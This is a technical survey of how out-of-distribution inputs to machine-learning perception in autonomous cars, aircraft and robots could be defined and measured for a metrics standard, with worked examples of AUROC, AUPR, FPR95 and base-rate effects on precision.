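# Metrics standards for verifying and validating how autonomous systems handle out-of-distribution inputs

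## What a metrics standard for out-of-distribution handling is, and who has asked for one

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots depend on machine-learning models trained on finite data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the data a model was trained on, relative to a stated reference distribution. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. OOD handling means detecting an OOD input and responding to it safely, or tolerating it without harm. A metrics standard for OOD handling would be a published document that specifies how to measure this, so that a developer, a test laboratory and a regulator get comparable figures for the same system.

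### A Chinese sign in front of a European detector

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), by safety researchers at the University of York, divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. It gives the example of a car built for the European market whose camera picks up a Chinese traffic sign. The sensing stage works and produces a sharp image. The error occurs at the understanding stage, where a neural network computes a score for each class of sign in its training set and outputs the class with the highest score. The Chinese sign belongs to none of those classes, so any class the network outputs is wrong. If that class is a speed limit, the planning software uses it and the controller adjusts the car's speed to a limit that nobody posted.

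Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that a neural network can deliver a wrong output with high confidence. The network's own confidence score is therefore a poor warning, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model during operation and raises an alert when the model's output should not be trusted. The monitor may be part of the network or a separate algorithm around it. A common design measures how much an input image differs from the training data and raises an alert when the difference passes a set limit.

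After the alert, the system falls back by stopping, handing over to a human or switching to a simpler controller. The choice depends on what went wrong. Ferreira and colleagues advise that when an input belongs to an unknown category, recovery should not rely on getting a better estimate of the right answer. A second camera, for example, would only take another picture of the same unknown sign. If the problem is a dirty lens, a backup sensor may well solve it.

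Such a monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss an OOD input by accepting it as familiar (a false negative, if OOD is the positive class), or it can raise a false alarm by rejecting a familiar input as OOD, as when an ordinary European stop sign triggers the fallback. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

### Shifts, domains and safety cases

The dirty lens and the Chinese sign illustrate two kinds of change. Write *x* for an input and *y* for its label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes but *p(y|x)*, the relation of labels to inputs, does not. For example, a stop sign looks different at night but still means stop. In a semantic shift, what the inputs contain or mean changes. Hodge and colleagues distinguish label shift from concept shift. In a label shift, *p(y)* changes, for instance because a new class appears, but *p(x|y)*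 does not. In a concept shift, *p(y|x)* changes but *p(x)* does not, as would happen if an authority gave an existing road sign a new meaning.

Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. Ferreira and colleagues would classify the Chinese sign as "novelty". They reserve "semantic shift" for familiar classes with unfamiliar attributes or surroundings, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data. Two laboratories that each report a detection rate under semantic shift could therefore be testing different things.

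The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system or component is designed to work, such as the types of road, the heaviest rain and the strongest wind. Safety claims hold only under those conditions. The ODD describes conditions in the world, so it need not match the distribution of the training data. For example, a rare European road sign may be within a car's ODD but still be unfamiliar to a network trained on only a few pictures of it.

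Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system is adequate for its real use. Both need definite criteria, and Hodge and colleagues want developers to write OOD requirements as numbers, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of phrases like "a robust OOD detector". Verification would check whether the traffic-sign monitor meets those rates. Validation would check whether a car with such a monitor is good enough for real streets, and it can fail even when verification succeeds. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues add that developers must keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system operates, because the environment changes.

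### Kinds of standard

A requirement in a standard is something a product or its developer must satisfy before anyone can claim conformity, while guidance is advice. International bodies often separate the two. For example, Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical specification registered as a project in 2024, is titled "Requirements", and Part 2 is titled "Guidance".

A process standard sets out how developers must work. It might require them to list hazards, keep test data away from training data and record each decision. A performance standard specifies the result they must achieve, such as a monitor that misses no more than a stated share of OOD inputs. There is reason to want both, because a firm can follow a careful process and still field a poor monitor, or score well on an unrepresentative test. The *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a project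 of the engineers' association IEEE, is closer to a process standard. It lets users define their own verification process according to their needs and resources, so two users may well produce results that can't be compared. IEEE's transparency standard, 7001-2021, instead sets measurable, testable levels that an assessor can use to determine how far a system complies (IEEE, 2022).

A performance standard has three parts. The metric is the quantity measured, such as the share of OOD signs that the monitor misses. The test method specifies how to measure it, including which images to use, how many, and on what hardware. The acceptance threshold is the value that the quantity must meet for the system to pass. A document can supply some of these without the others. SAE's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines metrics for how safely an automated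 vehicle drives, excluding fallback. It leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever applies the metrics until regulators, industry practice or research supply values. This suggests that a standards body could publish OOD metrics well before anyone agrees on thresholds, but two manufacturers could then both report a pass after meeting different thresholds.

### The call of October 2025

In October 2025, Hodge and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems need a "metrics standard which defines requirements and methods for the verification and validation" of OOD handling. They make this call in a short passage near the end of a long review and offer no draft text or thresholds.

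The call for a standard is Hodge and colleagues' own. They cite Greer and Trivedi (2024), *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, in support, but Greer and Trivedi do not ask for a standard. They come closest when they ask, as a question for future research, whether detection, segmentation, prediction and planning metrics suffice when a vehicle must judge its ability to handle a novel scene, or whether someone must also rate how novel the scene is, and over what time horizon.

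Greer and Trivedi's experiment shows what goes wrong without common rules. They converted road images into vectors with CLIP, a pretrained model that places pictures and text in a shared space, then grouped the vectors by distance and labelled any image outside every group as novel. Each pool from their vehicle-camera dataset held 500 images with a common property plus one planted image without it. The score was the number of images labelled novel, including the planted one, so 1 is perfect. Every score was 1 on pools from German motorway cameras, where a single snow, fog or accident scene was planted among normal traffic. On the vehicle-camera pools, scores ranged from 1 to 88 and averaged about 14. The score was 3 when the planted image was the only one with a pedestrian, and 88 when it was the only one without.

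These numbers are hard to apply to a car in service for two reasons. First, Greer and Trivedi tuned the distance threshold separately for each pool, to values between 0.35 and 0.65, and a vehicle on the road has no known answer to tune against. Second, they found that some of the surplus images were novel in an unplanned way, because rain, glare or motion blur had spoiled the view. They count these as unexpected successes, but a stricter scorer would count them as false alarms, and nothing in the field requires either choice.

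Hodge and colleagues say standard metrics should cover six properties of safety-critical systems, a list they take from Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues: auditability, data quality, explainability, monitorability, provability and robustness. They break down only data quality further. Data should be complete (it covers the ODD), relevant (the training examples contain no OOD items), accurate (collection and processing have introduced no unintended shift) and balanced within and between classes. They don't say how to quantify auditability or provability, which look like the harder properties to measure.

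They doubt that any single metric will be enough, mainly because missed OOD inputs and false alarms have different consequences. For a safety-critical system, they argue, keeping missed OOD inputs rare matters more than a high AUROC, a popular score that summarizes performance over all possible alert thresholds. But false alarms also slow the system down and erode the operator's trust. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of familiar ones would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

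Even errors of the same kind do not all matter equally. Hodge and colleagues borrow the example of a ground robot whose collision-avoidance model was trained in buildings with white ceilings. The model may register high uncertainty under a black ceiling, although the ceiling's colour is irrelevant to the task. A metric that rewards detecting every difference would favour a robot that halts there. Hodge and colleagues want metrics that take the task and the situation into account. They would also like a metric to separate near-OOD inputs, such as a new kind of sign that closely resembles a known one, from far-OOD inputs, which clearly do not resemble the training data. A pooled score can hide failure on the near-OOD inputs.

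Researchers disagree about what a monitor is for. Ferreira and colleagues argue that some OOD data are safe and some in-distribution data are dangerous, and they would rather grade monitors on how well they detect incorrect predictions. Hodge and colleagues accept that premise and criticise authors who treat OOD as a synonym for unsafe. But they see a reason to detect departures from the intended domain even when the output is right, because the safety case assumed that domain and the developer can guarantee nothing outside it. The two positions lead to different metrics, and a standard would have to choose between them or require both.

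### Projects at the standards bodies

A limited search of the listings of IEEE and the joint ISO/IEC AI committee found no project on OOD metrics. The closest match is *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal that the British Standards Institution (BSI) put out for comment. Its rationale, which is close to the York argument, is that training data often cannot represent the whole intended domain of use, and that good uncertainty estimates can support better runtime monitoring. But a monitor uses uncertainty estimates as input, and a document on how to produce them need not cover how to evaluate the monitor. ISO/IEC registered the proposal on 6 August 2024 as a future technical specification, TS 25223, and a listing of 30 May 2026 still had it at stage 20.00, the stage of a newly registered project.

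Two related IEEE projects predate the October 2025 call. The *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, approved as a project in November 2024, deals with interventions when a system behaves anomalously, which is the fallback stage of OOD handling. The *Standard for Human Intentions and Artificial Intelligence Alignment in Autonomous Driving Agent* covers a different subject, but it specifies evaluation set-ups, data, methods, metrics and a minimum set of scenarios, which is roughly what an OOD standard would have to contain. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a "zero drafts" project, which produces early drafts for private standards bodies to develop. NIST chose AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation as one topic for the project. That work could cover OOD metrics, though the topic is far wider.

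### What such a standard would have to settle

Suppose the maker of the European car reports that its monitor catches 95% of OOD signs. A buyer or regulator can do little with that figure without knowing whether the OOD signs were only Chinese ones or also included rare European signs and signs under snow, and whether a catch means that the monitor raised an alert or that the car slowed down in time. The test data matter as much, since a monitor that handles Chinese signs well may do badly on signs from a neighbouring country that look almost familiar. Statistical confidence matters too, because 19 catches out of 20 and 9,500 out of 10,000 both come to 95%, but the smaller test gives a much less certain estimate. Someone must also decide, preferably before the test, whether 95% is enough for this car at these speeds.

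Hodge and colleagues describe a development process in which independent testers verify the model before deployment, using data that its developers did not have during training.

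## Defining which inputs count as out of distribution

To test a monitor, someone has to label every test input as familiar or OOD and then compare the labels with the monitor's alerts. The labels depend on the reference, which could be the training set, the distribution it was drawn from, the ODD, or the set of inputs that the model gets right. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that no generally agreed definition of OOD data exists and that authors often leave theirs implicit. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) leaves the choice of reference distribution to each application. Because different references produce different labels, a detection rate means little unless the developer states which one was used.

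### Four possible references

Comparing an input with the training set itself makes almost everything OOD. Under one such definition, an image is in distribution if it lies inside the region of pixel space that the training images enclose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images almost always fall outside this region, so strictly speaking only the training images are in distribution.

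Researchers therefore usually define OOD relative to the distribution behind the training set. Nobody can observe that distribution directly, so by convention they hold back part of the dataset for testing and count that part as ID. This convention doesn't cover images from other sources. Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing amounts. At the second level, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly. The experimenter has to decide whether those pictures are OOD. One could instead call a set of pictures OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed threshold. That rule is clear, but it can't be used to label individual pictures.

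A distribution describes many inputs together, so for vehicles it matters whether a test scores single frames or whole trips. Sinha and colleagues point out that a training set mixes weather from many trips, while a car on one trip will probably meet only one kind. Each frame from a rainy trip may resemble some training frames even though the trip as a whole differs from the training mix. Frame-level and trip-level tests therefore need different labels.

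The ODD is easier to inspect because engineers write it down, using either physical quantities such as distance to the runway or properties of the input such as image brightness. But a written ODD can include inputs it should exclude. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe data that fall inside the stated limits only because the developers specified too few parameters. They call such data "novelty", a word that Ferreira and colleagues use for unknown classes. Setting separate limits on each parameter can also allow impossible combinations. An ODD that includes both Mach 0 and 15,000 feet allows an aircraft to be stationary at 15,000 feet, which is impossible because there is no runway at that altitude.

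The last reference is the model's own performance. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which the model's output is correct. An input outside that set is out of model scope (OMS), whether or not it resembles the training data. Two networks trained on the same data will probably have different scopes, so an OMS label applies to only one model and may change when the developer retrains that model.

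### ODD violations, OOD inputs and ID errors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines these references. It divides the inputs that might make a model fail into violations of the operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution inputs inside the ODD, and in-distribution errors, and matches each category with a type of monitor.

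An operational design domain (ODD) violation occurs when a system encounters conditions that its designers excluded. An ODD monitor checks conditions against explicit rules, often using data from other sensors, because an image alone may not reveal the aircraft's position. Engineers can verify and certify these rules.

In this scheme, an OOD input comes from conditions that the model should handle but that the training data did not cover well. An OOD monitor examines the input before the model runs. For a runway detector, Dario and colleagues measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges. Their monitor rejected an image if any of these four values was extreme compared with the training images.

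An in-distribution (ID) error is an input that resembles the training data but the model gets wrong. To catch these errors, an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of failure in the model's internal activations or output.

Dario and colleagues do not allow an OOD monitor to use the model's internal activations, because an anomaly in them could come from a strange input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly. Under this rule, most methods that the literature calls OOD detectors would be OMS monitors, because they use the model's activations or outputs.

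Hodge and colleagues define OOD inputs differently. They call an input outside the ODD "OOD with respect to the ODD", where Dario and colleagues would call it an ODD violation. They also count gaps in what the model has learned as OOD with respect to the model. One example is a traffic sign that the network failed to learn because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. Dario and colleagues would call the resulting mistake an ID error. Two laboratories using different schemes could therefore report different numbers of OOD inputs in the same test set.

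Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend defining the ODD first and collecting data to match it. But in their own dataset, LARD, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) lay inside the stated ODD. LARD contains runway images for vision-based landing, and its training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. The ODD required a marked and fully visible runway, clear daylight, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach zone. The zone ran from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4° to either side, with further limits on the descent path and on roll, pitch and yaw.

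The check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset doesn't record weather or lighting. Checking the other conditions could only have lowered the count. Dario and colleagues deleted the remaining 4,344 images before training. If they had kept them, an OOD monitor fitted to the full training set could have classified similar images in flight as in-distribution, even though the system was outside its ODD.

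Without weather data, their ODD monitor could not detect fog, so they added artificial fog to the test images and used the results to evaluate the OOD and OMS monitors instead. But the written ODD excludes fog, so by that definition those images are ODD violations.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Joris Guérin, who also co-wrote the three-way scheme, argued in 2022 with Delmas and others that researchers should stop evaluating monitors on OOD detection. They reasoned that a monitor's job is to stop wrong outputs. Researchers adopted OOD detection as a proxy for this because networks tend to do well on data that resemble their training data. But researchers don't need a proxy to evaluate monitors, because test images come with correct answers and they can check directly which ones the network gets wrong.

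Their experiments used three image collections as ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (pictures of house numbers). They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three contained unfamiliar classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. That gave 27 OOD sets and, with two network designs, 54 scenarios.

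They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image, and counted how many of the network's errors it would stop. In the 18 scenarios with unfamiliar classes, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%. The result was worse for altered and adversarial images, where the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

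This gap depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images and, necessarily, every image of an unfamiliar class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector misses 500 of the 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, it misses 500 of 600, or 83%. Unfamiliar classes are presumably much rarer on real roads than in these benchmarks, so Guérin and colleagues' figures may well understate the problem.

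They also compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, testing statistically whether one consistently beat the other. The monitors ranked differently at catching OOD inputs than at catching errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's internal activations for the training data and rejects inputs whose activations fall outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. A buyer who relied on OOD scores could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

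One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it shows that an input can be like the training data and still be unsafe for the model, even when it comes from the training set itself.

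Guérin and colleagues call the OMS target unambiguous, which is fair for image classification because a predicted class is either right or wrong. But a runway detector draws a box, and someone must decide how accurate that box has to be. The usual measure is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Most applications accept an overlap of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because landing is safety-critical. They also counted a whole image as wrong if it had one missed runway or one false box. Different rules would have given different OMS labels for the same outputs.

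### Why flag an unfamiliar input when the output is right

Hodge and colleagues flag departures from the intended domain because the safety case does not cover them. This reason is partly statistical. Suppose a runway detector is tested only on daytime images and makes errors on 1% of them. That result supports a claim about further daytime images but provides almost no evidence about night images. Success on the first night image adds little, because it may be luck. If half the images showed a runway, a model that guessed whether one was present would be right half the time.

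OMS scoring treats an alert on that first night image as a false alarm because the output was correct. A developer tuning the monitor to improve its OMS score would have reason to suppress such alerts. The aircraft could then keep flying at night, where nobody has measured the error rate, until the detector fails.

OMS monitors also depend on the model they check, so a disturbance that disrupts the model may also disrupt the monitor. In the runway experiment, the OMS monitor caught far fewer errors than the OOD monitor on most of the corrupted image sets.

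Guérin and colleagues show that a monitor can catch every OOD input and still miss model errors, and the argument for OOD detection doesn't refute this. If a standard required scores for both OOD detection and error detection, each test input would need three labels: whether it lies inside the ODD, whether it resembles the training data, and whether the model's output was correct.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

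Near-OOD inputs, such as a shop mannequin in front of a pedestrian detector, are usually harder to detect than far-OOD ones. Researchers therefore report results for the two separately, but they don't agree on the boundary between them.

In *OpenOOD*, near-OOD images show new classes but look similar in style to the ID images, and far-OOD images also differ obviously in style. When CIFAR-100 is the ID set, for example, CIFAR-10 is near-OOD and a set of handwritten digits is far-OOD. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical tables, defines the terms by distance from the training distribution. Its near-OOD data come from the same dataset as the training data, split by a feature such as age or gender, and its far-OOD data come from a different dataset. Elderly patients would be near-OOD for a model trained on younger ones under this definition, but not under *OpenOOD*'s, because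 they don't form a new class.

*COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs with only a covariate shift as ID, because a good classifier should cope with them. This convention is reasonable for comparing image classifiers, but in a vehicle standard it would make foggy images ID for a detector trained in sunshine, as long as they contained only familiar kinds of object.

Some difficult OOD inputs are closer to the in-distribution (ID) data than those in the usual near-OOD tests. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes "adjacent" OOD inputs, such as the same face with a different expression, and warns that existing near- and far-OOD benchmarks give too little assurance where ID and OOD data may overlap this much. Hodge and colleagues explain the difficulty as a gap between meaning and features. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus means something quite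 different from a real pedestrian, but its shape and texture are almost the same. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) finds that some benchmarks are too easy to be useful and that others contain OOD images that are practically undetectable.

Detection difficulty is a poor basis for separating near from far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) reports that researchers partly use it this way. If testers do the same, a low near-OOD score results partly from the definition, and a better detector would turn near-OOD inputs into far-OOD ones. It would be safer for testers to name the datasets or a distance measure before running the monitor.

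### Differences that matter to the task

Black ceilings are a covariate shift for the ground robot trained under white ones. If the robot's monitor raises an alert under a black ceiling, a standard has to specify whether that alert counts as a success or a false alarm.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) would count an alarm as false unless the robot performs worse. It scores each run between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure. New environments are OOD only if the robot's expected score there is higher than in the training environments. Black ceilings would therefore not be OOD if the ground robot collided in 2% of runs under ceilings of either colour, but they would be if collisions under them rose to 5%, perhaps because dark ceilings upset the camera's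 exposure.

The robot can't know its true expected cost, so Farid and colleagues calculate an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. An average cost above the bound in new environments is evidence that they are OOD. The bound equals the average cost in training plus a margin √*R*, where

*R* = (*d* + ln(2√*m* / (δ/2)³)) / (2*m*).

*m* is the number of training environments, and *d* measures how far training moved the robot's range of possible policies from its starting point. Because *d* is never negative, the margin with δ = 0.01 is at least 0.10 for 1,000 environments and 0.033 for 10,000. The rise from 2% to 5% would be smaller than both margins, so the definition would count black ceilings as OOD, but this method could not confirm it.

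The robot also learns the cost only at the end of a run, so this definition can label groups of environments but not a single image. If the only cost is a collision, the warning comes after the first collision. A cost based on how close the robot came to an obstacle could give earlier evidence.

Relevance also changes from moment to moment. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away. This is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree, so a score that weights both failures equally would be misleading.

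### Six images of a runway

In this example, a runway detector has the ODD of Dario and colleagues and was trained only on images inside it. A box counts as correct at an overlap of 0.7 or more. The six images below are invented.

| Image | Inside the written ODD? | Like the training data? | Output correct? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clear day, 2 nautical miles out, overlap 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No threat |
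| B. Similar view, overlap 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | ID error |
| C. Clear day, 5 nautical miles out, overlap 0.8 | No | No | Yes | ODD violation |
| D. Fog, 2 nautical miles out, no box | No | No | No | ODD violation |
| E. Clear day, closed runway with a cross painted on it, overlap 0.8 | Yes | No | Yes | OOD input (semantic shift) |
| F. Clear day, camera out of focus, no box | Yes | No | No | OOD input (covariate shift) |

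An ODD monitor that checks only position would catch C but miss D. In image E, the detector correctly finds the runway, but the runway is closed and landing there could be disastrous. The written ODD doesn't exclude closed runways, so E is an example of what Kaakai and colleagues call novelty. Adding a condition that excludes them would make E an ODD violation.

Suppose a monitor raises alerts on D, E and F. With the ODD as the reference, the monitor should have caught C and D but missed C, so its detection rate is 50%, with false alarms on E and F. With the training distribution as the reference, it should have caught C, D, E and F but missed C, so its rate is 75%, with no false alarms. With the model's errors as the reference, it should have caught B, D and F but missed B, so its rate is 67%, with a false alarm on E. Reducing the required overlap to 0.5 makes B correct and raises the last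 rate to 100%, though neither the detector nor the monitor has changed.

### What a developer would have to declare

Existing guidance leaves much of this open. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on definitions of the operational domain and the ODD but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes a tabular format. A standard for OOD metrics could require a table of that kind, along with these declarations:

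- The exact version of the training dataset, what the developer deleted from it, and what share of it lies inside the ODD.
- Each ODD parameter, with its unit, its range and any excluded combinations, and the sensor that will check it in service. If no sensor can check a parameter, as with weather in the LARD experiment, the developer should say which other monitor covers it.
- The rule for labelling a test input as OOD, including whether a covariate shift is enough and whether the label applies to a frame or a whole trip.
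- The datasets or distance measure that separate near-OOD from far-OOD inputs.
- What counts as a wrong output, with the tolerance, and the version of the model that produced the outputs.
- Any difference that the developer considers irrelevant to the task, with evidence. For ceiling colour, this could be a comparison of collision rates under white and black ceilings.

The developer would have to set the labelling rules before running the monitor, since the runway example shows how much changing them later can improve the score. Some inputs will still be disputed. Guérin and colleagues describe a benchmark whose makers had two people label images independently and kept only the images both considered OOD. This leaves out borderline images, on which a monitor is most likely to fail, so a standard should require developers to report results on disputed inputs separately instead of discarding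 those inputs.

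## Measuring how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs

Once the test inputs have labels, a tester can measure how well a monitor separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. The monitor's detector gives each input an OOD score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. The monitor raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Some metrics describe the alerts at one threshold, while others summarise the scores over all thresholds.

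### How detectors compute a score

Most detectors belong to one of four families. One family, confidence detectors, uses the model's own output. The last layer of a classifier usually gives each class *i* a probability *pᵢ*, and a common OOD score is 1 − max *pᵢ*. If a traffic-sign network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. This score takes almost no computation, but it fails when the network gives a wrong class a high probability.

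Feature-distance detectors compare the network's activations or outputs for a new input with those for the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d* = √((*o* − *μ*) *S*⁻¹ (*o* − *μ*)ᵀ),

where *o* is the vector for the new input, and *μ* and *S* are the mean and covariance of the training vectors for the predicted class. The covariance makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training data already vary a lot.

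Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on sunny motorways should rebuild them well but a foggy street badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score. The fourth family uses statistics of the input itself. For example, the runway monitor by Dario and colleagues used brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.

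The metrics below need only the scores and the labels, so they apply to all four families.

### The standard metrics on eight frames

With OOD as the positive class, let *TP* be the number of OOD inputs that trigger an alert and *FN* the number of missed OOD inputs. Let *FP* be the number of false alarms and *TN* the number of familiar inputs that the monitor accepts. Then:

- miss rate = *FN* / (*TP* + *FN*)
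- false-alarm rate = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*)
- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate (TPR), is 1 minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is also called the false positive rate (FPR). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

For example, a detector might score four familiar frames 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD frames 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If it flags frames that score above a threshold of 0.45, it misses one OOD frame and raises one false alarm, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 25% and its precision is 75%. With a threshold of 0.65, it raises no false alarms but misses half of the OOD frames.

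AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. The eight frames form 16 pairs of one OOD and one familiar frame, and the OOD frame scores higher in 14 of them, so AUROC is 87.5%. A detector that orders every pair correctly gets 100%, and one that scores inputs at random gets about 50%.

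AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common way to compute it is

AUPR = Σ (*Rₙ* − *Rₙ₋₁*) *Pₙ*,

where *Pₙ* and *Rₙ* are the precision and recall at the *n*th threshold, starting from the strictest. For the eight frames it comes to 89%.

FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the monitor catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only four OOD frames, the monitor has to catch all four. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.4, so the familiar frame at 0.6 triggers a false alarm and FPR95 is 25%.

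Unlike AUROC and FPR95, AUPR depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar frames in the test. If the test contained ten copies of each familiar frame, AUPR would fall from 89% to 63%, because each false alarm would happen ten times.

### When OOD inputs are rare

OOD inputs are presumably much rarer on the road than in benchmarks, which greatly lowers precision. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 camera frames are OOD, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 950 of the 1,000 OOD frames. It also raises false alarms on 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar frames. Only 950 of its 50,900 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 1.9%.

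At ten frames a second, the million frames last about 28 hours, and the monitor raises a false alarm about every two seconds. A car that slowed down for each false alarm would be unusable.

In general, with a share *π* of OOD inputs, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The same monitor has a precision of 95% when 50% of inputs are OOD, 68% when 10% are, and 16% when 1% are. To reach 50% precision when 0.1% of inputs are OOD, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%, roughly one-fiftieth of its current rate.

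This is why researchers recommend AUPR for rare anomalies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that AUPR takes the base rate into account, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too good when OOD inputs are rare. But AUPR reflects the base rate of the test set, which the tester chose, so an AUPR from a test with 10% OOD frames does not describe performance on a road where 0.1% of frames are OOD. If a developer reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate instead, readers can use the formula above to calculate precision for the share of OOD inputs they expect.

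The calculation wrongly treats frames as independent events. An unfamiliar sign may stay in view for thirty frames, and low sun may cause false alarms for several minutes. A monitor could also wait for three consecutive alerts before acting, which would remove isolated false alarms but delay the response. A standard should therefore require false-alarm rates per hour of operation as well as per frame.

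### Two meanings of FPR95

Many papers treat familiar (ID) inputs as the positive class. This convention doesn't change AUROC, but it changes what FPR95 measures. A true positive is a familiar input that the monitor accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Accepting all four familiar frames among the eight requires a threshold just above 0.6. The monitor then misses the OOD frames that score 0.4 and 0.5, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 25%. AUPR also changes, from 89% to 92%.

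The gap between the two rates that a paper could report as "FPR95" can be much larger. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors. One had an AUROC of 84.68%, a false-alarm rate of 46.34% when it caught 95% of OOD inputs, and a miss rate of 80.14% when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

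Papers have long been inconsistent about which inputs count as positive, and they still are. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* treats OOD as positive, while *OpenOOD* defines AUROC with ID as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that studies cite one another yet switch between the two versions of FPR95 without explanation. Two papers from May 2026 also use opposite conventions. *What Information Matters?* counts familiar inputs that trigger an alert as false positives, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counts OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

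Some documents are inconsistent about which class is positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as the positive class but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified. Under that definition the rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the miss rate. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) treats outliers as positive when discussing OOD detection, but treats safe scenarios as positive when relating the same four counts to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.

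A standard could avoid the problem by replacing the name with a description such as "false-alarm rate at 95% detection" or "miss rate at 5% false alarms", each of which has only one meaning. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) similarly reports the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, counting OOD inputs as positives.

The two versions also differ in how the tester sets the threshold. To find the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, the tester needs the scores of the OOD test inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned control agents, uses the highest threshold that still catches 95% of the anomalous scores. A car's developer can't set a threshold for service this way, because nobody has a sample of every unfamiliar input the car will meet. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate depends only on familiar data, which the developer has.

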